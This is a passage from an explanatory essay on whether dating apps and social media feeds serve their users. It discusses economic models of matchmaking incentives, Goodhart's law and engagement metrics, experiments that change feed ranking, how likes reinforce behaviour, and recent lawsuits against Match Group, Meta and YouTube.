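*Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching* (Wittbrodt 2026, first circulated in 2025) reaches a very different conclusion. Users are again of a high or low type, but the company does not know which. It offers two plans, each with its own price and mix of people to meet, and users choose between them.

Suppose a couple of two low types produces a total benefit of 4, a mixed couple 6, and a couple of two high types 10. Two mixed couples produce 12, but the same four people produce 14 if each is matched with their own type. The company can charge for the extra benefit, so it has a reason to sort people well.

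Wittbrodt proves that the company earns most when it introduces people only to their own type. Companies that sell a cheap and an expensive version of a product often make the cheap one worse, so that richer customers won't buy it. A dating company would not gain by filling its cheap plan with people unsuitable for low types, because those people are high types, and their presence would make the plan more attractive to other high types. The expensive plan would then be harder to sell. Mixing people would also waste value, because meeting a high type instead of a low one is worth 4 to a high type but only 2 to a low type.

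The company may still shut some people out. With the numbers above, it serves both types if half its potential users are high types, but refuses the low types if four fifths are. In the second case, the low types' fees would not cover the discount needed to keep high types off the cheap plan.

Wittbrodt's result still holds when users pay only while they search, the arrangement that is supposed to create the conflict. Users in his model foresee how long a search will take, so wasted time reduces what they are willing to pay. The result can fail if low types reject each other in the hope of meeting someone better. It also changes if the company can control how often people meet as well as whom they meet. The company may then slow down the cheap plan to steer high types towards the expensive one. A real dating company that sells extra visibility to users with few matches might have a similar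 incentive.

The two models disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gieselmann also finds that a company matches people well if it can charge each type whatever it likes. Real apps offer everyone the same few plans, at prices far below what many people would pay for a good partner. This seems closer to her uniform fee than to Wittbrodt's carefully designed menu. Wittbrodt assumes that couples split up at a fixed rate, however well suited they are, so poor matches bring no more repeat business than good ones. The result of Antler and colleagues depends on that extra business.

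Competition gives companies another reason to match people well. When the slot-machine team added rival sites to its model, users with a worse match became more likely to go elsewhere. As the chance of winning back a lost user fell towards zero, the most profitable match quality rose towards 1, a perfect match. *Matchmaker competition and technology provision* (Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan, 2018) also examines when matchmakers would hold back. According to INSEAD Knowledge, it found that intense competition pushes companies to improve their matching, while a monopoly that can charge a lot has more to lose when a customer leaves. Patient customers weaken the incentive to improve because they accept a cheaper, less effective service.

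Two of these researchers recommend commissions, or a large fee in advance, so that the company does not lose income when it succeeds quickly. This would deal with the delay in the worked example, but not with the problem that Antler and colleagues describe, because a couple who split up would pay the advance fee again.

It is unclear how much competition dating companies face. Leiken puts Match Group's share of the market at roughly two thirds, and Gieselmann cites evidence that users hardly see even Tinder and Bumble as substitutes. Bad matching can also become more profitable again when one company owns several apps. In the worked example, suppose two thirds of the people who quit in frustration move to another app owned by the same company, where they pay the same price and have the same chances. Across all its apps, the company then earns 171 per user from good matching and 200 from bad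 matching, even though bad matching still triples the rate at which people quit each app.

### What is known about the companies' conduct

None of the evidence from researchers, company accounts or the recent lawsuit against Match.com shows a dating company deliberately matching people badly to keep them paying. The nearest example is a recruiting firm. One of its senior executives told Wu and Padmanabhan that the firm had tried a less effective version of its technology because the existing one was satisfying clients faster than the sales team could replace them. The story is second-hand and the firm is unnamed. Wu and Padmanabhan say explicitly that they are not accusing matchmakers of providing poor technology on purpose.

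In 2014, OkCupid, a dating site that Match Group owns, disclosed that it had told some pairs with a low match score that their score was high. It said it wanted to find out whether the score itself influenced people. OkCupid deliberately deceived these users, but this is not evidence that it planned to prolong subscriptions.

The financial results are hard to interpret. Match Group's number of paying users had already fallen for eight quarters in a row when Lu wrote *Tinder’s paying users just keep running for the exits*. In the third quarter of 2025 it was down 5% on a year earlier, but revenue rose by 2%, to $914 million, because the average payer spent 7% more. If the company was trying to keep customers from leaving, it was not very successful. But these totals do not show whether people left with a partner or in frustration, or whether fewer people signed up, so they cannot be used to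 separate q from d in the worked example.

Hinge advertises itself as "designed to be deleted", in effect claiming that it tries to raise q. Quartr's *Match Group (MTCH) Q3 2025 earnings summary* notes that growth at Hinge offset a decline at Tinder in the second quarter of 2026. This fits the idea that a reputation for good matches attracts customers, although Hinge could be growing for other reasons.

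Hinge has also asked users who exchanged phone numbers whether they went on a date and whether they would want to see that sort of person again. The answers are a better proxy for a good match than swipes. But they describe a first date, and a company that profited from short relationships would also want first dates to go well.

Many users suspect a conflict of interest, and researchers have studied this suspicion using 7,043 reviews of Tinder and 30 interviews. Such sources are good evidence of what people believe about an app but poor evidence of how it ranks profiles, because a man with no matches can't see whether the software hid his profile or women saw it and passed. A platform can also show users few profiles without acting in bad faith. *Competing by Restricting Choice* models a dating platform that competes successfully by offering fewer candidates at a higher price. Each user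 has less choice but also faces fewer rivals.

A user has filed a proposed class action against Match.com in a New York federal court over its pricing. The user mainly alleges that Match.com attracts subscribers by advertising their "most compatible" matches without first disclosing that the feature costs extra (Varona, 2026). A company could mislead people about this price even if its matching were excellent. But if the allegation is accurate, Match.com sells its best matches separately, which gives it some reason not to make the basic service too good. A separate suit from 2024 alleges compulsive design.

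A company could also come to match people badly without anyone deciding to. Suppose engineers compare two versions of an app and keep the one with more renewals after a month. If d is 0.05 in both versions, 85% of subscribers renew when q is 0.10 and 90% renew when q is 0.05, so the engineers keep the version that finds fewer partners. They may believe that customers like it better. To learn otherwise, they would have to ask the people who cancelled whether they had met someone, and count a yes as a success even though the company lost a subscriber.

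## When engagement stops measuring what people want

The number of renewals stopped being a good guide to customers' happiness once the engineers used it to choose between versions of the app. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

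The same thing can happen with clicks on a feed. Suppose a company asks people who opened a clip to rate it from −5 (they wish they hadn't) to +5, and scores a clip that nobody opens as 0.

| Clip | Users who open it | Average rating from those who do | Average value per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A couple rowing in a supermarket | 30% | −1 | −0.30 |
| A friend's holiday | 20% | +2 | 0.40 |
| How to mend a puncture | 12% | +4 | 0.48 |

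Ranking by clicks puts the row first and the puncture clip last, the reverse of the order by value. Clicks still carry some information here, because the puncture clip has no value for the 88% who never open it. If only 8% opened it, the friend's holiday would be the better choice.

### Why the gap grows

Suppose a clip's click score is the sum of its value to users and the strength of its bait, such as a teasing thumbnail. The two are unrelated, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies) of one point. If the software picks the highest-scoring of 10 clips, the winner scores about 2.2 points above average, with half of that coming from bait on average. If it picks from 1,000 clips, the winner scores about 4.6 points above average, again with half from bait, so the score overstates the clip's value by about 2.3 points instead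 of 1.1.

Users still gain from the larger choice in this example, since the winner's value also rises from 1.1 to 2.3. A growing gap between a proxy and its goal doesn't have to leave anyone worse off. Users are worse off when adding bait to a clip reduces its value, for example when the clip holds back its ending for three minutes to keep people watching. Past a certain point, the software can then raise scores only by picking clips that are worse to watch. People who make clips can also learn what gets clicks and produce more of it, so bait may become more common even if nobody changes the software.

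### One user with two selves

Engagement can stop measuring what people want even when a company isn't greedy. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a company that only wants its users to be happy but can observe only what they do. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the researchers treat the reflective self's interests as the user's real ones.

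Nadia's reflective self decides whether to open the app. She then watches one clip after another. Until she has had enough, each clip is worth v to her on average, and it costs her 1, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each clip there is a probability q that she still wants more. There is also a probability p that the clip appeals to her impulsive self, in which case she goes straight on to the next one whether or not she has had enough. The researchers call p "moreishness". Her average session then works out as follows:

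clips watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

In both formulas the first term covers the clips she wants to watch, and the second covers those she watches after she has had enough. The extra clips are worth nothing to her and still cost 1 each. If v is 3 and q is 0.9, more moreish clips have this effect:

| Moreishness (p) | Clips watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
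| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, she would watch 34 clips and end up 4 worse off than if she had stayed away. She foresees this, so she doesn't open the app. If a company kept making its clips more moreish, its engagement figures would improve with every step until she abruptly quit. The most engaging feed she will tolerate, at p ≈ 0.952, gives her no net benefit.

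Longer sessions can also mean that she benefits more. If p is 0 and q rises from 0.9 to 0.95, she watches 20 clips and her benefit is 40. Sessions are about as long in the row with 19 clips, where her benefit is only 11, so the company can't tell from session length which kind of feed it is running. Quality and moreishness may also rise together. If the value of a clip is 3 + p, her benefit rises from 20 when p is 0 to 24 when p is 0.5, then falls back to 20 when p is 0.9, while the number of clips keeps rising. Her benefit is highest at a p somewhere between 0 and 0.9, and the company should have stopped there.

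Even without moreish clips, engagement can be a poor measure of benefit when content takes longer to deliver less. One video that solves Nadia's problem might be worth 10 to her, for a net benefit of 9. A series that takes five videos on average, each worth 2, has a net benefit of 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content in their model is worse for the user than the best available, it is either more moreish or holds her interest longer at a lower value per item. If nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has roughly equal value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit. They compare the first situation to a host who keeps refilling a bowl of crisps and the second to a host who keeps refilling a bowl of salad.

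The model is not based on data, and it makes the rather strict assumption that once Nadia has had enough, a clip that makes her laugh has no value. Someone who thinks that laughing has some value would put the best feed further down the table. The model also optimistically assumes that she accurately predicts how long she will stay. A real user who underestimated this might keep opening an app that made her worse off.

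### Asking people about their feeds

Clicks alone don't show whether people want what they click on, so researchers have to ask them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025). Twitter, now X, ranked tweets by how likely it predicted users were to engage with them in several ways, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for two minutes. The researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

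The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. After reading these tweets, people felt angrier (0.27), slightly happier (0.12) and worse about the other political side (0.17).

Overall, people wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. The unranked list of recent tweets had the advantage of coming entirely from accounts they had chosen to follow. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so engagement and stated preferences barely agreed overall and conflicted on politics.

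The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they assessed twenty tweets in a row, which few people normally do. The audit also covers a single moment. Twitter's algorithm had already influenced whom people followed and what they wrote, so the comparison may understate the algorithm's total effect.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten or so tweets that person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan material than the algorithm's feed. But nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so the feed was more one-sided. This analysis was exploratory, and with only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to include. When the researchers broke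 ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not become more one-sided.

Stated preferences therefore have their own problems. People may also describe the reader they would like to be. The direction of the error can even depend on the subject. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which found that ranking by stated preferences showed users less content from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did.

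### Products that users would rather nobody had

Someone can use a product deliberately, not on impulse, and still wish it did not exist. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a 2023 working paper. They asked how much a student would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Economists would usually conclude that the students were getting considerable value from the free apps.

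The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of everyone at the student's college at once, including the student's own. The average student would pay $28 for this on TikTok and $10 on Instagram. The two answers are consistent because a student who quits alone misses what friends are talking about. The $59 partly measures that loss, which the app itself creates and which disappears when everyone quits. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective trap and estimate that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users in their sample were worse off because the app existed.

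The exact sums should be read with some caution, because students at a college are unusually closely connected and it is harder to imagine a whole campus going offline than to imagine doing so oneself. But the reversal is large enough to matter. It also limits what any company can learn from behaviour, because a student in the trap still chooses to open the app every day. Dating apps could work in a similar way if single people stop meeting elsewhere once most of them are on the apps, but the students' answers provide no evidence either way.

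### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook once gave up some engagement in search of a better proxy for what people want. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly between friends and family, over passively consumed videos and articles. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result.

The software could not measure meaning, so Facebook's engineers chose things it could count. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported from leaked company documents that an early version of the formula gave a post one point for a like, five for a plain reshare and thirty for a substantial comment. But people write substantial comments when they are furious as well as when they are happy for a relative. According to the documents, Facebook's researchers warned that the new weights were rewarding outrage,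 and political parties in Europe told the company they were posting more attacks because those now spread further. One Polish party's team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative.

Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. The leaked documents are only a selection, and a party's account of its own posts is weaker evidence than an experiment. But the case fits Goodhart's law well, including in how the people supplying the posts behaved. Comments from friends may have been a good sign of a worthwhile conversation until people started trying to get them.

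### What happens when researchers change the feed

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues tested whether removing engagement ranking, which may fill feeds with hostility, would make people less hostile. Working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, they moved some users of each platform to a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months during the 2020 American election and left the others with the algorithm. The users who moved spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content. Their political attitudes and affective polarisation (the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one) did not detectably change. Related experiments that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources also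 found no effect on polarisation.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest that switching an algorithm off may not reveal the effects it has already had. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some participants had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching in both directions.

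People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more, by 0.14 standard deviations on a combined measure of engagement. Their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For instance, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. People who switched the algorithm off did not change their views. This may be partly because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching it off.

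This is a plausible but incomplete explanation of the null result from 2020. Only about a quarter of the participants started on the chronological feed, so the main finding rests on roughly 1,200 people who had deliberately avoided the algorithm and may react to it differently from everyone else. Switching feeds in either direction had no effect on party allegiance or affective polarisation. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* that the effects on opinion were small by conventional standards but had appeared after only seven weeks.

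In the experiment, people who switched the algorithm on used X more but reported no significant change in their satisfaction with life. Life satisfaction is a broad measure, so the experiment could have missed small benefits or harms from a change to one app. Still, a company could not have inferred from the extra use that its users were better off.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed one aspect of the feed, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes everything at once. A browser extension used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to political opponents or contempt for democratic rules, and moved them up or down the feed. The study followed 1,256 people for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the first three days as a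 baseline. Feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100 among participants who saw far fewer of these posts, and cooled by 2.5 degrees among those who saw more. The researchers equate each of these shifts with about three years of the long-term change in American attitudes. Participants' anger while scrolling also fell or rose with their exposure to these posts, but that effect had gone by the final survey.

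Neither change had a significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. Likes and reposts were both higher when hostile posts moved up, as a critic of engagement ranking would expect, so a larger experiment might find a small effect.

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) dispute the broader claim that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to harmful content and that social media is a primary cause of polarisation. The experiments give that claim little support. A two-degree change in warmth is a real effect for a week's scrolling, but it leaves most of the hostility between American parties unexplained. Engagement is still a poor proxy for what people want if they keep reading political tweets they say they don't want, whether or not their opinions change.

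### Alternatives and their costs

Few people answer surveys about their feed, so a company that ranked by the answers would have vastly less data than it gets from clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest using surveys to check engagement instead of replacing it. A company could ask people at the end of a session how satisfied they were. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish, and the company should give less weight to time spent. It could also ask how long people had meant to stay. In the example above, Nadia wants 10 clips and watches 19 when p is 0.9. The nine extra clips are a sign of moreishness that the company couldn't detect from session length alone. The company shouldn't try to eliminate regret altogether, because people would also have no regret if they never opened the app.

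Another possibility is to rank by whether people come back over weeks or months. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so returning is better evidence of benefit than staying. *System-2 recommenders* (Agarwal et al., 2024) builds a recommender on this idea, treating the pull of an impulsive session as short-lived and the pull of a useful one as lasting, and tests it on simulated users. A company that adopted it would have to wait much longer to learn whether a change had worked. Returning is also a coarse signal. At a moreishness of 0.95, Nadia still opens the app for a net benefit of 1 when she could have had 20, and students caught in a collective trap come back too.

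Bridging-based ranking instead favours posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide, or that have qualities such as curiosity and compassion that should help them get along. In the largest test so far, Stray, Baker and colleagues (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026) used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American users from September 2024 to February 2025. They assigned 9,386 people to their ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives moved bridging posts up, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. Of the other three, one replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, another added posts that contradicted stereotypes of the parties, and the third added news from reliable sources.

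Taking the five together, affective polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations, and the gap in warmth between the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. People spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy for the other side.

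The pooled figures are modest evidence for bridging in particular. Only two of the five alternatives significantly reduced polarisation on their own. One combined bridging with less toxicity, and the other added news. In the first, less toxicity may have contributed as much as bridging. Stray and colleagues expect the effect to be larger if a platform changed everyone's ranking. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants probably saw plenty of ordinary feeds on their phones, and a platform-wide change would also change what people choose to post.

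An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, had a better result for users. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 active users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. The third feed, which the researchers designed, ranked toxic posts and very frequent posters lower and constructive posts higher. Its users saw less outrage than those on the engagement-based feed, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more. The engagement-based feed made people see their network as more hostile to the other party, but it did not significantly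 change what they posted, liked or shared. Bluesky's users lean left and had chosen a network with few political opponents, so the same design might be less popular on X.

None of these trials measured lost revenue, the cost that matters most to a company. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) points out that social media platforms earn the vast majority of their income from advertising, so they depend on people seeing and clicking as many ads as possible. Spending 22 fewer seconds on Facebook is negligible for one person, but across all of Facebook's users it adds up to a loss that the company would notice long before a change of a degree and a half in warmth.

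## How likes and matches train behaviour

Feeds and dating apps show users how other people respond to them. A photograph gets likes, and a right swipe sometimes leads to a match. If the response makes a person more likely to repeat the act, psychologists call it reinforcement. B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist best known for studying reinforcement, put rats and pigeons in boxes where pressing a lever or pecking a disc could release food, and varied how often the food came. When the food stopped, animals that had received it unpredictably usually kept trying for longer than those that had received it predictably.

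Unpredictable matches make it harder for dating app users to tell when to stop swiping. If exactly every twentieth right swipe brings Nadia a match, she knows something has changed as soon as a twentieth swipe brings nothing. If each right swipe instead has a 5% chance of a match, the average is the same, but she will go twenty swipes without a match 36% of the time and sixty swipes about 5% of the time. A long dry spell is therefore weak evidence that she should stop. A pigeon rewarded unpredictably faces the same problem, although it does not work out probabilities.

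Matches arrive irregularly without anyone designing them to, because each one depends on whether a stranger also swipes right. Designers can still make use of this irregularity. According to *Citizens Versus the Internet*, Tinder's co-founder Jonathan Badeen acknowledged that behaviourist research had inspired the app's algorithms. His acknowledgement is good evidence of the designers' intentions, but not of how much the algorithms affected users.

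### Learning, imitation and leaving

If posts on a network grow angrier over a year, users may have learned that anger earns them likes, or they may be imitating angry posts that did well for other people. Calmer users may also have left, which researchers call attrition.

When some users leave a platform, average behaviour there can change even if no individual behaves differently. If 50 users are angry in 40% of their posts and another 50 are angry in 10%, and all post equally often, 25% of posts are angry. If 30 of the calmer users leave, the share rises to 31%. On a dating app, people who like many profiles may find partners sooner and delete the app. The remaining users would then be pickier on average, even though none of them had changed.

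Researchers can avoid this mistake by following the same people over time, but the results then describe only those who stayed. To separate learning from imitation, they also need to control which posts people see and how many likes they get.

### Likes and how often people post

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues tested whether people post more often when their posts get more likes (*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, 2021). They analysed about a million posts by 4,168 people, about half of whom posted on Instagram and the rest on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening.

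They adapted a model of how animals decide how fast to press a lever. Posting again quickly takes effort, but waiting means missing likes. In a simplified version, the cost of waiting t hours is:

cost = C / t + R × t

C sets how much the effort matters, and R is the average number of likes per hour. The best wait between posts, in hours, is t = √(C/R). If C is 1,600 and Nadia's posts bring her 1 like an hour, her best wait is 40 hours. At 4 likes an hour, it is 20 hours.

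The full model, which updates each person's expected reward after every post, described the behaviour of about 70% of the Instagram users better than a model with no learning did. Instagram users waited about 18% (roughly eight hours) less before posting again when their reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, the reduction ranged from 8% to 18%.

These records can't rule out other causes. Someone who has just got a puppy may post more and also get more likes. The Instagram users had posted 418 times each on average, so the sample probably contained few people who got no likes and stopped posting.

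In an experiment, 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Fictitious users gave each post 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes. Neither attrition nor the content of the posts can explain this difference, so likes do seem to affect how often people post, at least over 25 minutes. The effect was weaker among participants who reported having more Instagram followers.

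People don't always learn from feedback as the theory predicts. Lindström and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people whose posts got negative ratings later wrote worse posts.

### Likes for outrage

Likes may also affect what people say. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues collected 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users for *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). Half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the other half about an airline that dragged a passenger off a plane. The researchers trained software on 26,000 hand-labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, along with blame or a wish to punish.

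If the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the model predicted 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. Small effects may add up across a large network, as the researchers argue, but one user's feedback cannot keep doubling for long, so the effect on one person probably won't compound. Users with a longer history of tweeting also responded less to recent feedback.

People also seemed to imitate the accounts around them. They expressed more outrage if those accounts were more politically extreme, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's own politics. Brady and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that outraged people may choose to follow extreme accounts.

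Their two experiments, with 120 participants each, tested imitation separately from learning through likes. Participants first scrolled through twelve tweets from an imaginary network, nine of them outraged for one group and none for the other. They then chose thirty times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and saw how many likes each post got. Their first choice measured imitation, because they had not yet received any likes. In the first experiment, the group that had seen outrage chose the outraged tweet by odds of about five to one, while the other group leaned towards the neutral tweet. Outraged tweets then earned more likes, and both groups chose them more often over the rounds.

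The participants had an incentive to collect likes, so the experiment shows that people can learn which tweets get likes, but not how much they care about likes in ordinary life. In the second experiment, the group with the calm feed got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose them, so likes can train people to be calm as well as angry. The studies also measured only what people expressed, and Brady and colleagues suggest that people may express outrage online without feeling it.

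*Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that readers overestimate how outraged the writers of posts are, and so come to believe that their network is more hostile than it is. People who copy what they think is normal may therefore be copying more hostility than is normal. But in the Bluesky experiment, which Brady also worked on, a feed with much more outrage did not significantly change what people posted.

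Some of the hostility people see online may come from users who were hostile to begin with. Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen reported in 2022 that people who are hostile in political discussions online tend to be hostile offline too. A feed can make these people more visible without training anyone to be hostile.

### Rejecting more as the profiles go by

*A Rejection Mind-Set* (Pronk and Denissen, 2020) tested whether people become more likely to reject others the longer they swipe. All the participants were single, heterosexual and aged 18 to 30, and saw one photograph at a time.

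| Participants | Photographs | Fall in the chance of acceptance, first to last |
|---|---|---|
| 315 online workers | 45 or 90 hypothetical partners | 29% |
| 158 people recruited mainly at a Dutch university | 40 or 45 other participants | 29% |
| 305 online workers | 50 hypothetical partners | 29% for women, no clear fall for men |

In the Dutch experiment people could get real matches, and the researchers later emailed participants their matches' addresses. A woman's chance of a match fell by 70% over the task, while men's did not fall significantly. The first group became pickier mostly within the first 13 photographs, but the Dutch participants hardly changed until after the thirtieth.

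Attrition is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers compared each person's early choices with the same person's later ones. The participants had not learned from matches either, since they got none while swiping. In the third experiment, they still became less satisfied with the photographs and expected fewer people to like them back, even though the researchers had made each block of ten photographs about equally attractive. These changes statistically accounted for the fall in acceptance.

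Pronk and Denissen first suspected choice overload, the idea that too many options make people less willing to choose or less happy with their choice. But people who saw 90 photographs did not accept a smaller share overall than those who saw 45. The best predictor of another rejection was how many people a participant had already rejected. This suggests that rejecting people becomes a habit. However, rejections increase as participants see more photographs, so the researchers advise caution in separating the two effects. Boredom could also contribute, since participants could not stop and come back later, as Nadia can.

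In a more direct test of choice overload with 152 students, those who picked a partner from 24 online profiles were less satisfied with their choice a week later than those who picked from 6 (Medical Xpress, 2017). However, a 2010 review of choice overload experiments, mostly on consumer goods, found an average effect close to zero.

These results are difficult to check on a real app. In *Polar Similars*, a study of Hinge data, researchers suspected that one choice influences the next, but Hinge limited daily choices, so consecutive swipes might have been days apart. In the research behind the Houston trial, recent matches made people pickier, whereas Pronk and Denissen's participants became pickier after rejecting people, without any matches. Both processes could affect the same user, so a fall in Nadia's likes doesn't show whether she is doing well or badly.

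### Users who think the app is scoring them

People who believe an app is scoring them may try to raise their score by changing their photographs, liking fewer profiles, or deleting their account and starting again. Stories about these tactics are common, but they don't show how many people use them or whether they work.

A new photograph might well bring Nadia more likes, but she will find it hard to tell whether the photograph made the difference. Suppose 10 of 100 men like her old photograph, and 14 of another 100 like a new one in which she wears a hat. If the two photographs were equally good, chance would produce a gap of four or more likes about two times in five. She may conclude that the hat worked and keep wearing it. Skinner saw something similar when he fed pigeons at regular intervals regardless of what they did. Some began to turn in circles or swing their heads, apparently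 because they had happened to be doing so when food arrived.

If an app copied chess ratings exactly, users could raise their own ratings by liking fewer people, though Tinder never published such a rule. Nadia's rating would move in the opposite direction to Ben's, as a chess opponent's does, so in the earlier example she would lose 24 points for liking him and gain 8 for passing. She could best raise her rating by rejecting everybody, but then she wouldn't meet anybody.

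Starting again with a new account could help for a while. Suppose Ben's rating of 1400 reflects his popularity, new accounts start at 1500, and only women rated 1500 see him. With K at 32, he would lose half of the extra 100 points after about 16 showings on average. He would also lose his existing matches and the record of his likes, so collaborative filtering would have no data on him at first. If the company promotes new profiles for other reasons, a reset could look more effective than it is.

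These tactics also make swipes harder to interpret. The Hinge user who liked varied profiles was trying to influence the recommendations, but the software could easily have counted those likes as real preferences.

### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Researchers usually measure social media addiction with questionnaires. On the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, people report how often in the past year they have, for instance, felt a growing urge to use social media, tried to cut down and failed, or used it so much that their work suffered. The Problematic Tinder Use Scale covers similar symptoms for Tinder. A high score is a warning sign but not a diagnosis. Someone waiting anxiously for a message from a particular person may think about the app constantly without being addicted to it. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gambling disorder and gaming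 disorder, but not social media addiction.

Trials in which people cut back their use provide better evidence than questionnaires about how the apps affect people. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users' well-being rose slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations, and they continued to use Facebook less after the payments ended. Many participants could evidently stay off Facebook when they had a reason to.

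*Digital Addiction* (2022), by Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, comes closer to testing for compulsion. People who were temporarily paid to use social media less continued to use it less after the payments ended, which suggests habit. People also used it less when they could set limits on their future screen time, which suggests they had trouble controlling themselves. The researchers' economic model attributes 31% of social media use to self-control problems. That share depends on the model, but the trial supports the view that people would not have planned some of their use. Neither trial studied dating apps.

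Other findings are correlations. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being* (2024) reports that people felt 0.19 standard deviations more outrage when they had been using Twitter than when they had not. The study compared each person with themselves at different times, so lasting differences between users cannot explain the result. But a shocking news story could both make someone angry and lead them to open Twitter.

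The popular claim that likes cause addictive "hits" of dopamine, a chemical involved in reward and motivation, goes further than this evidence. Lindström and colleagues say their data do not directly show whether heavy use is addictive, and they took no brain measurements. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a theoretical paper, says the neural mechanism linking outrage and online engagement to reward processing is hypothetical. "Habit" is therefore a safer word for most users, although some people may well have a more serious problem.

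### Allegations, verdicts and preliminary findings

On Valentine's Day 2024, six users sued Match Group in a federal court in California. They allege that the company built addictive, game-like features into its dating apps Tinder, Hinge and The League that keep people swiping and paying. Match Group called the suit ridiculous and said it tries to get people on dates and off its apps. The complaint is one side's account, so it isn't proof of how the apps work or affect users.

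The case against Meta and YouTube has gone much further. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that both companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, had settled before the trial.

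In June the judge refused to order a new trial, and in July Meta and YouTube appealed. The verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits, according to the Associated Press's *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict* (2026). Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

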